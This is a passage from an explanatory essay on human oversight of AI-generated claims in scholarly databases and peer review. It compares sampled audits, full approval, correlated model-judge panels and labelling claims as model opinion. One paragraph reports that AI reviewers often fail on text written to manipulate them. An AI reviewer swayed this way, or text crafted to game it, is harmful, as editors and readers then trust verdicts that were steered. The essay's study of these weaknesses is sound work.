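However, people stop using a system that raises frequent false alarms. Only 7.4% of the reviews that HalluPeer's trained detector flagged contained a hallucination, so an editor who opened a dozen flagged reviews and found nothing wrong would probably ignore the next one.

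### Guidance from Cochrane and its partners

Cochrane and three other organisations that support systematic reviews jointly published *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025). It makes researchers responsible for the whole review, including the decision to use AI, and calls for human oversight. Researchers must also report any use of AI that "makes or suggests judgements". These judgements include whether a study qualifies for the review and how likely its results are to be biased, so the requirement covers much more than opinions about importance.

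These principles don't specify how much oversight each task needs. In a talk at IQWiG, a German institute that evaluates medical treatments, Flemyng advised researchers to decide what performance is acceptable by considering the potential impact of errors and the degree of human oversight. This is close to weighing p against L and d. There is no agreed threshold, so Flemyng (2025), in *Understanding expectations for evidence synthesis when using AI*, surveyed 92 people about how accurate reviews should be with and without AI.

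### Alternatives to approving everything

Automatic checks suit facts that can be looked up in a reliable record, such as whether a reference exists. In a test of 100 references, Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, found that specialised academic search tools almost never invent one, because they retrieve real papers and use ordinary code to verify each citation. They can still cite a real paper for a claim it doesn't support.

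A **sampled audit** is useful when p is unknown. If a checker tests 150 randomly chosen accuracy figures and finds no errors, the rate of errors this checker would catch is probably below 2%, because the upper 95% limit is about 3/n when a sample of n contains no errors. That rate is p × d, the quantity used in the rule. With L at $50, checking another figure would prevent at most $1 of harm, so the remaining figures aren't worth $7.50 each to check. For a database of 10,000 notes, the audit would cost $1,125 instead of $75,000.

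Auditing a sample doesn't correct the claims outside it, and an average can hide a field in which the model does badly. The auditors also need to look for evidence themselves. Niwa and colleagues had two more annotators relabel 50 claims, and all three sets of labels agreed on 94% of them. But the new annotators were given the passage used for the original label, so they couldn't find out whether a different page contradicted it.

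**Full approval** means that a person checks every claim of a given kind. It takes a lot of work, but people can sometimes limit it to part of the material. In *A human-LLM collaborative annotation approach for screening articles*, combining a model's labels with manual checks cut the number of articles people had to label by about 80%.

**Several readers** are most useful for judgements, as long as their errors are independent. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine model judges that shared so many errors that it was worth only about two independent votes. The earlier formula for averaging ratings gives a correlation of about 0.44 between these judges' errors. At that correlation, adding more judges of the same kind could never raise the panel's worth above about 2.3 votes (1/0.44).

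The remaining options are to **publish a claim as the model's opinion**, with the model's name and the date, or to **leave it out**. A label accurately identifies the claim's source, but readers may overlook it, and it disappears if someone copies the claim into another database. Leaving the claim out avoids these problems but makes the note less useful.

For the invented paper, these options might be combined as follows:

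| Part of the note | For a database that people browse | If a costly decision depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. The cited work exists | Automatic check | Automatic check, with a person looking into failures |
| 1b. The dataset comes from it | Sampled audit | Full approval |
| 2. Accuracy and number of test items | Sampled audit | Full approval, with the table beside the claim |
| 3. Code address | Automatic check that it works, with a sampled audit of whose code it is | A person opens the repository |
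| 4. Type of method | Sampled audit against a written rule | Two independent readers |
| 5a. No earlier test on doctors' notes | Publish the search and the closest paper | A specialist searches again with other terms |
| 5b. Different enough to count as first | Leave out | Several specialists |
| 6. An important advance | Leave out, or label as the model's opinion | Several specialists, who answer before they see the note |

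### Should people make all the judgements?

Some researchers would leave all claims about novelty and significance to people. One reason is that authors can learn to tailor their writing to a model. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) presents an AI reviewer whose scores correlate well with human ones, but this system and others often failed on text written to manipulate them. A model that agrees with experts in a test may therefore agree with them less once authors know it is judging their papers.

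*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) argues that agreement with human reviewers can be a misleading target, because the reviewers may themselves be relying on superficial signs of quality. It says AI should help people verify claims rather than imitate their verdicts. Some reviewers prefer to avoid language models altogether. All four reviewers of *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) had opted into a policy at ICML 2026, an AI conference, that barred any use of language models in reviewing.

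The main argument against reserving judgements for people is that people aren't very good at them either, as the NeurIPS experiments showed, and a specialist may know little about a paper just outside their own topic. Such a rule also doesn't create more specialists. Many reviewers already use AI, so a busy one might ask a model and sign the result. Readers would then get the model's opinion under a person's name, which is worse than getting it labelled as the model's.

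A model's rough ranking can also be useful when a mistake would do little harm. Someone with 300 new papers and time to read ten has to choose somehow, and a bad suggestion wastes perhaps an hour. The same judgement could do serious damage if a funder used it to reject a grant.

The case for reserving judgements for people is therefore strong when they affect someone's career, funding or medical care, and weak when they only help a reader choose what to open next. Where people are needed, they have to form their own opinion, because approving a model's draft encourages them to rely on it too much. Five specialists who each spend an hour on a paper would cost at least $250, or $2.5 million for a database of 10,000 papers, so most databases will have to do without a human verdict on claim 6.
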